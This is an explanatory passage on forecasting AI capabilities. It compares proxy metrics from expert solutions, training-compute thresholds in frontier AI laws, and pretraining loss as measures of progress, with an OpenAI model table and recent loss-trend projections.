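Proxy measures are meant to detect progress before scores improve. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give a model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each token from the ones before. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the important steps when given the earlier ones. The researchers combined 10 basic measures, such as how highly the model ranks the expert's next token, with 8 ways of deciding which tokens matter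 most.

They tested these measures in three ways:

- Early checkpoints from a training run predicted accuracy after up to 18 times as much computation, with about half the error of existing methods.
- A combination of the measures ranked 18 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on hard reasoning tests. Its average correlation with the true ranking was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general text.
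- Models with 4 to 90 million parameters were enough to predict which of 25 training datasets would work best for a model with 1 billion.

The first test comes closest to forecasting an ability. It predicts how a model will do after more training, not how a larger model will do. This is an advantage if outcomes depend on the seed, because the seed of a run in progress is already fixed. A forecast within a run might therefore show which cluster that model will end up in, while a forecast from one size to another can at best give the odds of success. Howe's method has the same advantage.

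### Why compute is a poor guide

Frontier AI laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. The threshold is easy to apply, but it works only if the same amount of compute keeps producing roughly the same abilities.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress, or improvement in training methods, has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable models available, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, though the largest may have taken more.

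If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. Anthropic has proposed lowering the legal threshold to 10^25, which would bring more of its own models under the rules, but at that rate of progress the new threshold would be as outdated in two years as the old one is now.

Zhang and colleagues' results show the same drift in open models. On hard maths problems, later models kept scoring higher than the curve fitted to earlier models predicted for the same compute. The curves for four other benchmarks were much more stable, so the threshold for one ability can move while the threshold for another stays roughly the same.

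A fixed conversion rate between better methods and more compute can't correct for this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most efficiency gains to two changes whose benefit grows with scale: the switch from an older type of network to transformers, and a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The many smaller improvements that work equally well at every scale added up to less than a tenfold gain. An improvement may therefore help large models much more than tests on small ones suggest.

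Compute used to be a better guide to a model's capability. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, describes an earlier analysis that found that more compute had contributed more to progress in language modelling than better algorithms had. Compute also remains important for research, since developers use it for experiments as well as for the final training run. But Kaplan argues that the total compute used in a single training run no longer shows how capable the resulting model is.

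### Loss as an alternative

Loss reflects better training methods, because a model that learns more from the same compute has a lower loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed loss as a common measure of progress. He published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from OpenAI's own code that had not been used in training. The losses were measured after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

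Kaplan objects that this leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. The table compares four OpenAI models on loss and on an index that combines their scores on many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

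This is consistent with the loss thresholds Du and colleagues found. Their models had learned from the same text and had not gone through reinforcement learning, so loss was a good summary of how they differed. Loss works less well for comparing models that developers have trained further in different ways.

### What has been tested on frontier models

The tests of fine-tuning, precursors, fitted curves and proxy measures described above used small or open-weight models. Howe's calibrated forecasts, the most precise of them, come from two-layer networks. The largest model in Patel and colleagues' ranking test had 70 billion parameters, and that test compared finished models rather than predicting a new ability.

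Developers make forecasts for their frontier models. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made it a goal to predict benchmark results from smaller training runs, and Kaplan says that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Outsiders usually can't check such forecasts because companies rarely publish the data.

Independent researchers can fit trends to the public results of frontier models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four overall measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted held-out results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by models that reason before they answer. Extending the earlier, slower trend would have predicted too little progress. Such forecasts also cover only overall capability, which could rise smoothly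 while a particular ability appears abruptly.

Pachocki comes closer to forecasting when new abilities will appear, and expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, but that figure was observed after the event. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

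The second figure is a real forecast that may soon be testable. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times faster than before. At that rate, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. But Pachocki's forecast doesn't specify which abilities will appear, so almost any impressive result in that range could seem to confirm it.
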